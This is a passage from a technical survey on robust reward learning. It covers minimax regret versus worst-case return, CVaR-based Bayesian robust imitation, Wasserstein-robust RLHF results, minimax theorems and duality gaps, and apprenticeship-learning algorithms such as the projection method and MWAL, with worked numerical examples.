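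Dynamic programming, the usual way to solve such tasks one step at a time, does not help directly. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves that, for any single reward, regret equals the expected sum over steps of the gap between the chosen action and the best one. But an adversary that optimised each step separately could use a different reward at each step. Regan and Boutilier reject this because it gives the adversary too much power.

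Other versions of the problem are hard for different reasons. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the single deterministic policy that minimizes worst-case regret is NP-hard even for a finite list of environments, which may differ in their transitions as well as their rewards. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves related hardness results for uncertain transitions. Lutz and colleagues also study cases where the true environment becomes known just before deployment, so developers can prepare several policies and pick one. Going from one policy to two gave the largest reduction in regret, often to near zero.

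Regan and Boutilier wanted minimax regret mainly for choosing questions to ask a user. Each question had the form "is r(s, a) at least b?", and they chose the state-action pair whose reward was most uncertain after weighting by how often the minimax-regret policy or the adversary's policy visited it. In 20 random tasks with 50 unknown rewards each, fewer than 100 queries on average reduced worst-case regret to zero, although the intervals for the rewards still had 68 per cent of their original total length. The remaining uncertainty did not affect which policy was best. In a larger task, allocating computing resources between two servers, their queries covered about 12 per cent of the 900 state-action pairs, compared with about 68 per cent when worst-case return guided the same strategy. Regret-guided queries also produced better worst-case returns, except in the first few rounds.

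*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, a later paper by Regan and Boutilier, tried to speed up the regret calculation. The adversary needs only nondominated policies as benchmarks. A policy is nondominated if no other policy does at least as well under all the plausible rewards and better under some. There are usually too many of these policies to consider, so the method keeps a small selection and revises it as the user answers questions.

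### Regret with demonstrations

Minimizing worst-case regret need not lead to imitation, unlike maximizing worst-case advantage over an expert. If the reward set contains only rewards under which the expert's regret is at most ε, the minimax-regret policy's worst-case regret is also at most ε, and it may be lower than the expert's. Including the zero reward in the set doesn't change worst-case regret, because every policy has zero regret under it.

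Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply minimax regret to neural networks. They replace the unknown best policy with a second trained policy, the antagonist. Training alternates between improving the antagonist under the current reward, improving the main policy, and changing the reward to widen the gap between them, with a penalty if the reward stops explaining the demonstrations. They prove that the exact minimax-regret policy is acceptable for the task if the set contains suitable rewards and some policy has low regret under all of them. Alternating gradient steps may not find that policy, however, and training underestimates regret if the antagonist is weak. When they added the method to an existing algorithm for learning from fixed data, scores on simulated robots rose from 81 to 93 for HalfCheetah and from 113 to 121 for Ant, and did not change for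 Walker2d. The method also did better than standard imitation methods when the test maze differed from the one in the demonstrations.

### A compromise between the average and the worst case

Both worst-case yardsticks ignore how probable each reward is. With a posterior distribution over rewards, a learner can instead maximise average return, but this may accept a small chance of disaster. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the two:

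maximise λ · E[ ψ(π, R) ] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ ψ(π, R) ].

Here R is a random reward drawn from the posterior, and ψ is either the policy's return or its advantage over the demonstrator. The second version is called "baseline regret", although it does not involve the best policy for each reward. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. With 2,000 equally likely rewards and α = 0.95, it averages the policy's 100 lowest values of ψ. The objective ignores risk when λ = 1 and uses only CVaR when λ = 0.

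Suppose the robot's shortcut is equally likely to be worth −9 or 13. Its average is 2, compared with 1 for the known road. With α = 0.5, the shortcut's CVaR is −9. Its score is then 2λ − 9(1 − λ), which exceeds 1 only if λ is above 10/11 (about 0.91).

CVaR has a computational advantage over the simpler rule of maximising a low percentile of return, which is NP-hard. It can be written as

CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of ( σ − E[ max(σ − X, 0) ] / (1 − α) ),

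and because return is linear in μ, the whole problem becomes a linear programme over μ and σ. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Xu and Mannor had earlier used linear programming to compute every efficient trade-off between performance under the nominal rewards and under the worst ones. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the CVaR method to continuous states and actions. For language models, the parameter β of Hahami and colleagues, which moves an ensemble's score between its mean and its minimum, offers a similar choice.

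One test concerned an ageing machine with an uncertain cost of neglect, which was low on average but occasionally very high. At λ = 1 the policy never replaced parts, while at λ = 0 it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages of ageing and always in the fourth. In another test, a demonstration crossed only white cells of a grid, which left the cost of red cells uncertain. The most cautious policy avoided red entirely when scored by advantage over the demonstrator. When scored by return, it took a shortcut through one red cell, because some plausible rewards made white cells costly too and a longer route would cross more of them.

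On the grid, both versions did better than an older max-min method and a risk-neutral one, but Brown and colleagues evaluated all of them under the same posterior that their own method optimised against. If that posterior is wrong, λ and α control the wrong risk. The right λ also depends on the job. In Brown and colleagues' example, caution makes more sense for a car that meets an unknown object on the road than for a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern.

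### Regret around a learned reward for language models

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, brought minimax regret to language models. Their reward set starts from the learned reward r̂ and includes every distribution over reward functions within a Wasserstein distance δ of it for each prompt. This distance is the least average change in the rewards needed to turn one distribution into the other. Since return is linear in the reward, only the mean of each distribution matters, and Wang and colleagues prove that the possible means form a simple ball:

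‖s − r̂‖_p ≤ δ,

where s and r̂ list the rewards of all n responses to one prompt. With p = 1, the adversary may change the rewards by a total of δ. If the policy can choose its response probabilities freely for each prompt, each prompt becomes a separate problem.

The adversary's best move then has a formula. Let β be the policy used as the benchmark. For fixed β, the most the adversary can add to the regret is δ‖β − π‖_q, where q is the dual exponent, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. The total is convex in β, so its maximum occurs where β always gives a single response i. Writing eᵢ for that policy, the worst-case regret is

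max over i of { r̂ᵢ − ⟨π, r̂⟩ + δ‖eᵢ − π‖_q }.

For p = 1 the norm is 1 − πᵢ. The calculation is much easier than Regan and Boutilier's, mainly because a one-step task has only n deterministic policies to use as benchmarks. With many steps, the number of such policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

The best policy for p = 1 has what Wang and colleagues call a water-filling structure. With the responses numbered from the highest learned reward to the lowest, every response except the first gets probability max(r̂ᵢ − t, 0)/δ, and the first gets the rest. The level t starts where the amounts max(r̂ᵢ − t, 0), including the first response's, add up to δ. If the sum of r̂₁ − r̂ᵢ over the responses above t exceeds δ, t rises until it no longer does. A larger budget lowers the level and gives more responses positive probability.

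With learned rewards of (1, 0.8, 0) and δ = 1, the level is 0.4, because the first two rewards exceed it by 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to 1. The minimax-regret policy is therefore (0.6, 0.4, 0). If the adversary raises the first reward to 2, the policy earns 1.52 and its regret is 0.48. If it raises the second to 1.8, the policy earns 1.32 and its regret is also 0.48. For worst-case return, the adversary lowers the reward of the policy's most frequent response by 1, so the policy's score is ⟨π, r̂⟩ − δ · max πᵢ. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) maximizes this score.

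| Policy | Return under the learned rewards | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The worst-case-return policy always gives the first response when δ is below 0.2, then jumps to an even split between the top two once δ passes 0.2, ignoring which scores higher. The minimax-regret policy changes gradually, giving the second response a probability of 0.5 − 0.1/δ for δ between 0.2 and 1.8. Worst-case advantage is even more cautious. With δ = 1, shifting a share m of probability between responses gains at most m under the learned rewards, and the adversary can take m away, so any baseline policy is itself an optimal choice.

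Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks the responses correctly, the minimax-regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case-return policy. This result is of limited use, because when the ranking is correct, always giving the top response is best and neither kind of robustness is needed. If the learned reward had the top two responses in the wrong order and the true rewards were (0.8, 1, 0), the worst-case-return policy would earn 0.90 and the minimax-regret policy 0.88.

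### The training algorithm and its results

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the practical algorithm starts from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The algorithm adds a bonus to each learned reward before this comparison. In the exact theory, the whole bonus δ goes to the response with the largest r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ, one with a high learned reward that the policy gives too rarely. Wang and colleagues replace this maximum with the smooth function τ log Σ exp((r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ)/τ), which spreads the bonus over several responses and can be estimated from a sample. They increase δ with the policy's KL divergence from the initial model, because the learned reward is likely to be less accurate on unfamiliar responses.

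These approximations weaken the link to the theory. The smooth function can differ from the maximum by up to τ log n. The experiments use τ = 2 and responses of at most 128 tokens, so with a vocabulary of about 150,000 this limit is about 3,000, while the measured improvements in reward are below 3. The bonus is also sensitive to differences in probability within a group. If 16 responses have equal probabilities and equal scores, and the budget is 40, the published formula gives each a bonus of 2.5. If one of them is a million times less likely than the others, every bonus falls below 0.0001. Whole responses can easily differ that much in probability, so the bonus may have been very small for many groups.

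The experiments trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on prompts from a public dataset of conversations. The proxy reward model had 184 million parameters and agreed with a separate gold reward model on 85.7 per cent of pairs. Each run lasted 300 updates with 16 responses per prompt, and the results are averages over five random seeds. All figures below are improvements over the initial model, measured when the gold reward peaked.

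| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, spread bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO (proximal policy optimisation) | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Worst-case regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| BSPO (discourages responses unlike the data) | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 |
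| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| InfoRM (penalises unusual internal features) | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |
| Worst-case return | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

Worst-case return came last, well below methods with no protection. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is too cautious. The result does count against worst-case return over a ball that treats every response as equally uncertain. It is weaker evidence against using worst-case return with confidence sets built from comparisons, because those sets are narrow where the data are informative. The paper's appendix also describes a fixed budget for this method, whereas the winning version's budget grew during training.

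The lead over GRPO is smaller, and its cause is harder to identify. The version closest to the theory, which gives the whole bonus to one response, did worse than GRPO, so the gain depends on the smoothing and the growing budget. None of the methods used a KL penalty, the most common defence. The ensembles combined five small reward models of other kinds, so their low scores may partly reflect weaker proxies. The gold model never supplied rewards during policy training, but it labelled the 20,000 pairs used to improve the proxy, and Wang and colleagues also used it to tune their method's settings. A developer without a gold model would also not know when the peak had arrived.

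Two further tests varied the quality of the proxy. When the proxy agreed with the gold model on 73.6 per cent of pairs, over-optimisation was more severe and the methods differed more. With 95.2 per cent agreement, all the methods performed similarly. Neither test used human judges or a larger policy.

### The case for a floor

Maximising worst-case return protects against harm even when the best available policy would have done much better. In the earlier example, a shortcut is worth either −9 or 13, and a known road is worth 1. The minimax-regret policy takes the shortcut 55 per cent of the time, because missing a gain of 12 counts for more than a loss of 10. Under the bad reward, its expected return is about −4.5, while the known road guarantees 1. If −9 stands for an injury, few people would think the possible gain makes up for it. Regan and Boutilier note that Leonard Savage, the statistician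 who first suggested minimax regret, did not endorse it.

Minimizing worst-case regret can also lead a language model to give untested responses. In the earlier example with responses a, b and c, suppose a is worth 1, b is worth 0.5 and the untested c is worth anything from 0 to 2. Maximizing worst-case return means always giving a. Minimizing worst-case regret means giving a and c half the time each, because c might be the best response. If c is worth 0, the expected reward of this mixture is 0.5, which is the kind of bad outcome that pessimism was meant to prevent.

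Wang and colleagues' bounds show the same problem. Their bound on the shortfall of the worst-case-return policy depends on how well the data cover the best policy. Their bound for minimax regret depends on how the best policy differs from every policy that would be optimal under some plausible reward. The second bound can be smaller when those policies resemble each other, but it becomes large if one of them favours responses that are rare in the data.

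A floor on value needs a scale with a meaningful zero, such as money or the number of injuries. Preference comparisons don't determine a zero, so for most language models the floor has to be a worst-case advantage over a reference policy that people already accept. The reference policy also gives the learner a sensible fallback when the reward model is poor. As δ grows, both of Wang and colleagues' robust policies approach a uniform distribution over all possible responses, which for a language model means random strings of tokens.

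## When max-min and min-max give the same answer

Training is easier in the min-max order, but the robust guarantee comes from the max-min order. A small example shows when the two orders agree.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and two reward functions are plausible, r₁ = (1, 0, 0.4) and r₂ = (0, 1, 0.4). A policy that always gives the same response can guarantee at most 0.4, by choosing C. Randomising equally between A and B gives an expected reward of 0.5 under either reward function.

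Now suppose the adversary moves first. If it must choose r₁ or r₂, the policy responds with A or B, respectively, and earns 1. If the adversary may also choose a weighted average of the two, (w, 1 − w, 0.4), the policy earns the larger of w and 1 − w. The adversary then chooses w = 0.5, and the policy earns only 0.5.

| | Policy always gives one response | Policy may randomise |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary picks r₁ or r₂ | max-min 0.4, min-max 1 | max-min 0.5, min-max 1 |
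| Adversary may also pick an average | max-min 0.4, min-max 0.5 | max-min 0.5, min-max 0.5 |

The duality gap is 0.6 when neither player mixes, 0.5 when only the policy does, 0.1 when only the adversary does, and zero when both do.

### Three minimax theorems

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixing by both players closes the gap in every finite game. Let M be a table of payoffs with one row for each option of the maximising player and one column for each option of the minimising player. If p and q are probability distributions over the rows and columns, then

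max over p, min over q, of pᵀMq = min over q, max over p, of pᵀMq,

and some pair of distributions is a saddle point. In the example, M has three rows (the responses) and two columns (the rewards). A distribution over r₁ and r₂ has the same effect as an average reward, because return is linear in the reward.

Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, extended the result from finite tables to payoffs f(x, y), where one player chooses x to maximise f and the other chooses y to minimise it. The two orders give the same value under three conditions:

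- The set of x's and the set of y's are both convex, and at least one of them is compact (in finite dimensions, closed and bounded).
- f is quasi-concave in x, which means that for every y and every number c, the x's with f(x, y) ≥ c form a convex set. It is also quasi-convex in y, so the y's with f(x, y) ≤ c form a convex set for every x and c.
- f is upper semicontinuous in x and lower semicontinuous in y. It may jump, but at a jump it takes the higher value as x varies and the lower value as y varies.

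Quasi-concavity is weaker than concavity. It requires only that a blend of two options is never worse than the worse of the two.

Sion shows with an example that the continuity condition matters. The maximising player chooses x and the minimising player chooses y, both from 0 to 1. The payoff is 0 if x is below 1/2 and y = 0, or if x is at least 1/2 and y = 1, and otherwise it is 1. If the maximising player chooses first, the minimising player can always get 0 by choosing either y = 0 or y = 1. If the minimising player chooses first, the maximising player can always get 1. Every other condition holds. Ordinary returns avoid this problem because they are linear, and so continuous, when there are finitely many states and actions. A pass-or-fail score on a policy's failure rate could have this problem.

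Fan, in *Minimax Theorems*, a report from 1952, dropped the requirement that averages of options exist at all. For reward learning, his condition on the adversary's side is that the payoff is convex-like. For any two rewards r and r′ in the set and any α between 0 and 1, the set must contain some reward r″ with

J(π, r″) ≤ αJ(π, r) + (1 − α)J(π, r′) for every policy π.

The reward r″ need not be the average of r and r′, as long as it is at least as bad as that average for every policy. Fan's theorem also requires the mirror image of this property for policies, a compact reward set, and a payoff that is lower semicontinuous in the reward. The set of policies needs no further structure. Sion points out that neither his condition nor Fan's implies the other.

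Adding the reward (0, 0, 0.4) to r₁ and r₂ gives a set of three isolated points that is convex-like, because the new reward gives every policy a return no higher than any average of the three does. Both orders then give 0.4. The set is no longer convex-like if the score subtracts the return of a baseline policy that gives every response some probability. C beats such a baseline under (0, 0, 0.4), so that reward is no longer the worst one for every policy. In general, a reward that scores some responses below the baseline must score others above it, so r″ has to equal the average of r and r′ up to a constant. The set must then be convex, apart from constants added to its rewards, unless the adversary's objective has a further term, such as the fitting loss for which Liu, Lu and colleagues assume convex-likeness.

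### A proof by repeated play

The max-min value never exceeds the min-max value, so to prove them equal, one only has to show that the min-max value is no larger than the max-min value. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, showed this for finite games by analyzing repeated play.

Suppose there are n candidate rewards, scaled so that returns lie between 0 and 1. In round t the adversary puts weights wₜ on the rewards, and the policy player chooses πₜ, a best response to the weighted average. The adversary then multiplies each reward's weight by β raised to the power of πₜ's return under that reward, with β slightly below 1, and rescales the weights to sum to one. Rewards under which the policy did well therefore lose weight. Freund and Schapire prove that this adversary is a no-regret learner. Over T rounds with a suitable β, the average return it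 concedes exceeds that of the best fixed reward in hindsight by at most

Δ = √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n) / T.

Let w̄ be the average of the adversary's weights, and let π̄ be the mixed policy that picks one of π₁, …, π_T at random. The proof is a chain of comparisons.

1. The min-max value is at most the best return against w̄, because w̄ is only one of the adversary's options.
2. That return is at most the average, over rounds, of the best return against wₜ, because a policy chosen separately for each round does at least as well as one policy for all rounds.
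3. That average is what the players actually scored, because each πₜ was a best response.
4. The actual score is at most the worst-case return of π̄ plus Δ, by the no-regret bound.
5. The worst-case return of π̄ is at most the max-min value.

The min-max value is therefore at most the max-min value plus Δ. Since Δ shrinks to zero as T grows, the two values are equal.

In the three-response example, the weights start even, so A and B tie. If the policy player chooses A first, and β is 0.895 (the value from the bound for T = 100), the weight on r₁ drops to 0.472 and B becomes the best response. Playing B brings the weights back to even, and the cycle repeats. After 100 rounds the policy player has chosen A and B 50 times each, so π̄ is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Its worst-case return is 0.5, although every policy in the sequence has a worst-case return of 0. The average reward is (0.486, 0.514, 0.4), against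 which no policy earns more than 0.514. The value of the game is therefore between 0.5 and 0.514, a gap of 0.014, compared with the guaranteed 0.125.

The argument also works when both players learn gradually instead of computing best responses. In a theorem that covers a wider family of games, *Optimistic Online Learning in Symmetric Cone Games* (2025) bounds the duality gap of the averaged strategies by the sum of the two players' regrets divided by T.

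The averaging is essential in *Optimistic Online Learning in Symmetric Cone Games*, as it is in Freund and Schapire's proof. The adversary's memory of earlier rounds is also essential. Paul Christiano notes in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that players who train only against each other's current strategy can cycle indefinitely.

### Making the policy side convex

Return is generally not quasi-concave in a policy's action probabilities, so Sion's theorem does not apply to them. Suppose a robot enters a left or a right room and then decides whether to pull the lever there. Pulling either lever earns 1. One policy always goes left and would pull only the left lever, and another always goes right and would pull only the right lever, so both earn 1. If we average their action probabilities state by state, the robot enters each room half the time and pulls the lever there half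 the time, so it earns 0.5, less than under either original policy. Return is generally not quasi-concave in a neural network's parameters either.

Occupancy measures avoid this problem because return is linear in them and the achievable ones form a polytope, a bounded convex set with flat sides. If the robot flips a coin at the start and then follows one of the two policies throughout, its occupancy measure is the average of theirs, and the robot earns 1. For finite tasks, Sion's conditions therefore hold whenever the reward set is convex. The reward set may even be unbounded, because the theorem requires only one of the two sets to be compact, and the polytope is.

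A mixed policy also collapses to a single ordinary policy. If the mixture picks policy i with probability λᵢ, and μᵢ(s) is the total occupancy of state s under policy i, the single policy is

π̄(a | s) = Σᵢ λᵢ μᵢ(s, a) / Σᵢ λᵢ μᵢ(s).

This weights each policy by how often it visits the state. Only the left-going policy reaches the left room, so the collapsed policy copies its behaviour there and pulls the lever. It does the same in the right room, and earns 1. In states that no policy visits, the choice of action makes no difference. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) say in *Of Moments and Matching* that the order of play can change only "for certain representations of the policy". A mixture that collapses in this way is one of their two examples.

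For a language model, the formula applies token by token, with the text so far as the state. The weight on each model's next-token probabilities must rise or fall with the probability that model gave to the text so far, so averaging two models equally at every step would give the wrong mixture. In practice it is easier to pick one model at random for each response.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), applied von Neumann's theorem directly by treating each deterministic policy as one option in a finite game. With 50 states and 4 actions there are about 10³⁰ such policies, but the theorem holds for finite games of any size. The adversary chooses non-negative weights, summing to one, on known features of the reward.

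They then used the change of order to show that the learner can match the expert. In the min-max order, the reward is fixed first, so the learner can pick an optimal policy for it, which does at least as well as the expert. The min-max value of the advantage over the expert is therefore at least zero. The max-min value is the same, so some mixed policy has a worst-case advantage of at least zero.

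Syed and Schapire add that at least one policy in the mixture must meet the same guarantee by itself under the true reward. In the three-response example, that policy is A if r₁ is true and B if r₂ is true. The learner does not know which reward is true, but it can still preserve the guarantee by keeping the mixture or collapsing it.

The guarantee holds only on average, however. If r₂ is true, a policy that chooses between A and B with equal probability gives about half its users a worthless response, while C would have given everyone 0.4. A developer who draws one policy at the start and deploys it everywhere takes a larger risk, because every user may get A. The collapsed policy has the same expected return but spreads the risk over many responses. If even one bad response is intolerable, the 0.1 gained by randomising may not be worth the risk.

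### Making the reward side convex

Adding averages to a reward set doesn't change the max-min problem, but it can change the min-max answer. In the earlier example, it lowered the value from 1 to 0.5. If the adversary must choose a single member of an ensemble, the policy can exploit that choice.

The developer can turn an ensemble of K reward models into a convex set of rewards without adding a network. The developer keeps all K models and lets the adversary choose their weights, so the reward for a response is the weighted average of the models' scores. Confidence sets for linear rewards and the set of rewards that explain an expert are already convex.

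Subtracting a fixed baseline policy's return preserves all of this, because the advantage is still linear in the reward and in the occupancy measure.

### Equal values do not make every best response robust

The saddle point of the three-response game pairs the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) with the reward (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). Suppose a developer computes this reward and passes it to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. As in the earlier two-response example, A and B tie, so always giving A is optimal. That policy scores 0.5 in training but earns 0 if r₂ is true, less than always giving C would earn.

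Ties like this are typical because, at a saddle point, every response that the robust policy uses must be a best response to the worst-case reward, so all of them have the same score. The reward identifies which responses to use but not in what proportions. Ordinary reinforcement learning need not find the right proportions either, because some deterministic policy is optimal for any fixed reward. In the example, no deterministic policy guarantees more than 0.4.

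When the two values are equal, every max-min policy is a best response to every min-max reward, but a best response to a min-max reward may not be a max-min policy. It is robust only if that reward is also the worst one for it. The policy that always gives A is a best response but isn't robust, because r₂ is worse for it. A trained policy therefore still needs a separate search for its own worst reward.

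One fix is to average the policies played, as in the proof, and deploy the mixture instead of the last policy. In small problems, we can also solve for the robust policy directly with a linear programme. With K rewards, it maximises v subject to ⟨μ, r_k⟩ ≥ v for every k and the flow equations on μ. The dual variables for the K reward constraints are the adversary's weights.

Adding a strictly concave term to the policy's objective also makes max-min and min-max give the same policy. With a KL penalty of strength τ, for example, every reward has exactly one best response. The max-min policy of the penalised game is the best response to the worst-case reward, so optimising for that reward must find it. Liu, Lu and colleagues prove this for their penalised game.

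With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the best response to (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) is proportional to (e⁵, e⁵, e⁴), or about (0.42, 0.42, 0.16). Its worst-case return is about 0.48, which is below 0.5 because the penalty keeps some probability on C.

A weaker penalty reduces that shortfall but makes the result more sensitive to errors in the reward. An error of δ in the difference between two scores changes the log-odds of the two responses by δ/τ. The table compares the exact saddle reward with (0.51, 0.49, 0.4), which is off by only 0.01 for each of A and B.

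| Penalty weight τ | Worst-case return, exact reward | Worst-case return, reward slightly off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0 | anything from 0 to 0.5 | 0 |

A learned worst-case reward will usually have errors much larger than 0.01, so a unique best response is not enough. The penalty must also be large compared with the error in the reward.

### Networks of fixed size

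Swamy and colleagues assume that the policies and the adversary's functions each form a convex, compact set. The set of all policies meets this assumption, but the set of functions that a fixed-size network can represent usually does not, and averaging two networks' parameters can produce a function unrelated to either.

A gap can appear even when the reward changes smoothly with its parameters. Suppose a reward network has one parameter, an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, and outputs (cos θ, sin θ, 0.4). It can represent r₁ and r₂, but the rewards between them lie on an arc instead of a straight line. The max-min value is still 0.5, because every policy's worst reward is at one end of the arc. The min-max value is 0.71, reached at 45 degrees. A developer who took 0.71 as the guaranteed return would overstate it by 0.21.

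In principle, max-min and min-max are equal again if both players can randomise over networks. With 16 bits per parameter, an architecture has finitely many possible networks, so von Neumann's theorem applies. But the bound from the proof is of little practical help. For a reward network with a billion parameters, ln n is about 11 billion, and Δ falls to 0.1 only after more than two trillion rounds. Real games may converge far sooner, as the three-response game did, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

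If the players have infinitely many options, max-min and min-max can differ even when both players can randomize. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. Whatever distribution one player announces, the other can name a number that almost certainly wins, so moving second is always an advantage. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias and colleagues, 2023) defines a game's fat-threshold dimension, which measures how long a sequence of options the game contains in which each option beats the ones before it, as larger numbers do here. When this dimension is finite, the paper's algorithm finds an approximate saddle point using only best responses. Each player keeps a list of options, and the players take turns adding to their lists. The bound on the number of rounds can be exponential in the complexity of the game.

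These results also assume that each player can find at least an approximate best response. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) notes that for the policy this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and suggests that guarantees for simple tabular methods might carry over to a network with enough capacity, but makes no claim about efficiency. Gradient training can stop at a policy that is better only than similar policies, and then neither the averages nor the final policy is guaranteed to be close to a saddle point.

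### Regret needs distributions over rewards

Sion's theorem does not justify changing the order of play when the payoff is regret, the shortfall from the best policy for the same reward. The theorem requires regret to be quasi-concave in r, but regret is convex in r because the best achievable return is a maximum of linear functions of r. For example, the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) has regret 0.5 under r₁ and under r₂ but zero under their average, so the rewards with regret of at least 0.5 do not form a convex set, as quasi-concavity requires.

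The order of play therefore affects the regret. If the learner moves first, its best policy is again (0.5, 0.5, 0), with a worst-case regret of 0.5. If the adversary chooses a reward first, the learner picks the best policy for that reward and has zero regret. Adding averages to the reward set does not close this gap, because the learner can also respond optimally to an average.

The adversary needs to keep the reward uncertain. If it announces only that it will flip a coin between r₁ and r₂, every policy has an expected regret of at least 0.5. The coin flip gives each policy the same expected return as the average reward (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), but not always the same expected regret. For example, always giving A has no regret under the average reward but an expected regret of 0.5 under the coin flip.

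If P is a distribution over rewards, the expected regret is the average of the best achievable returns minus J(π, E_P[r]). This is linear in P and in the occupancy measure, so for a finite list of rewards the order can change. The smallest worst-case regret then equals

max over P of { E_P[ max over π′ of J(π′, r) ] − max over π of J(π, E_P[r]) }.

The first term is what a learner earns on average if it learns the reward before choosing a policy. The second term is what it earns if it knows only P. Minimax regret is therefore the value of learning the true reward, under the prior that makes this information most valuable. In the example it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This helps explain why regret worked well for Regan and Boutilier as a way to choose which questions to ask.

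In the delivery robot example, the known road is worth 1 and the shortcut is worth either 0.9 or 10. The least favourable prior gives the valuable shortcut a probability of about 1.1 per cent. Under that prior the shortcut is worth exactly 1 on average, so the two roads tie again. A policy trained on the average reward may then always take the known road, which has a worst-case regret of 9, far above the minimax value.

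## Solving the game by repeated play when rewards are linear

The strongest guarantees hold when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed or a marker for leaving the road. The learner knows the k features φ(s) of each state but not their weights w, and the reward is r(s) = w · φ(s). A policy affects its return only through its feature totals,

F(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ],

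because the return equals w · F(π). Papers on this case usually leave out the factor 1 − γ, so a feature that equals 1 at every step has a total of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. The adversary has only k weights to choose, however many states there are.

Suppose a car has two features, speed and safety, and the learner can mix three policies. Policy A is fast and careless, with totals (8, 2). Policy B is slow and careful, with totals (2, 8). Policy C is bad at both, with totals (1, 1). The expert is mediocre, with totals (3, 3).

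### Matching the expert's feature totals

The earliest method, from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), looks for a policy whose feature totals are within a distance ε of the expert's totals F_E. If the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, the policy's return is within ε of the expert's, so the method does not need to identify those weights. Their projection method finds such a policy as follows.

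1. Start with any policy, and let m be its feature totals.
2. Set w = F_E − m. These weights reward the features that m has too little of and penalise those it has too much of.
3. Find an optimal policy for the reward w · φ, and compute its feature totals.
4. Draw a line from m to the new totals, and move m to the point on it that is closest to F_E.
5. Stop if m is within ε of F_E. Otherwise go back to step 2.

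Every m is a weighted average of the totals found so far, so a mixed policy with the same weights has totals equal to m. In the car example, m starts at the totals of policy C, a distance of 2.83 from the expert's. The first round finds A and cuts the distance to 1.70, and the second finds B and cuts it to 0.07. The resulting mixture follows C 51 per cent of the time, because matching a mediocre expert means often driving badly. An even mixture of A and B would have totals of (5, 5), which is better than the expert on both features.

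In Abbeel and Ng's own driving experiment, the learned policy also closely matched the demonstrator. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. In that style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the human and 0.133 for the learned policy. In the most careful style, the averages were 0.0000 and 0.0001. In another experiment, on a grid of 128 by 128 cells whose reward depended on 64 regions, the method approached the expert's return with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied the expert's actions.

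### The MWAL algorithm

Syed and Schapire drop the goal of matching the expert and maximise the worst-case advantage over it. They assume that the true weights are non-negative and sum to one, with features between −1 and 1. The value of the game is

v* = max over mixed policies ψ, min over w, of w · F(ψ) − w · F_E.

The adversary's best response to a fixed policy is to put all the weight on the feature where the policy compares worst with the expert. The even mixture of A and B beats the expert by 2 on both features, so its worst-case advantage is 2, and no other mixture does better.

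Their algorithm, MWAL (Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning), applies the method from Freund and Schapire's *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999) to this game.

1. Estimate F_E by averaging the discounted feature sums of the expert's trajectories. Give every feature a weight of 1, and set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), where T is the number of rounds.
2. Rescale the weights to sum to one, and find an optimal policy for the resulting reward.
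3. Compute the policy's feature totals. For each feature i, rescale its surplus over the expert to a number between 0 and 1, gᵢ = ((1 − γ)(Fᵢ − F_E,ᵢ) + 2)/4.
4. Multiply the weight of each feature i by β raised to the power gᵢ, so that features on which the policy beats the expert lose weight relative to the others. Go back to step 2 until T rounds have passed.
5. Return the mixed policy that picks one of the T policies at random, each with probability 1/T.

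In the example, the weights start equal, and A and B tie. If the planner picks A, which is 5 ahead of the expert on speed and 1 behind on safety, weight shifts towards safety and B becomes optimal. Playing B restores equal weights, and the cycle repeats. After an even number of rounds, the mixture is half A and half B, and the planner never picks C.

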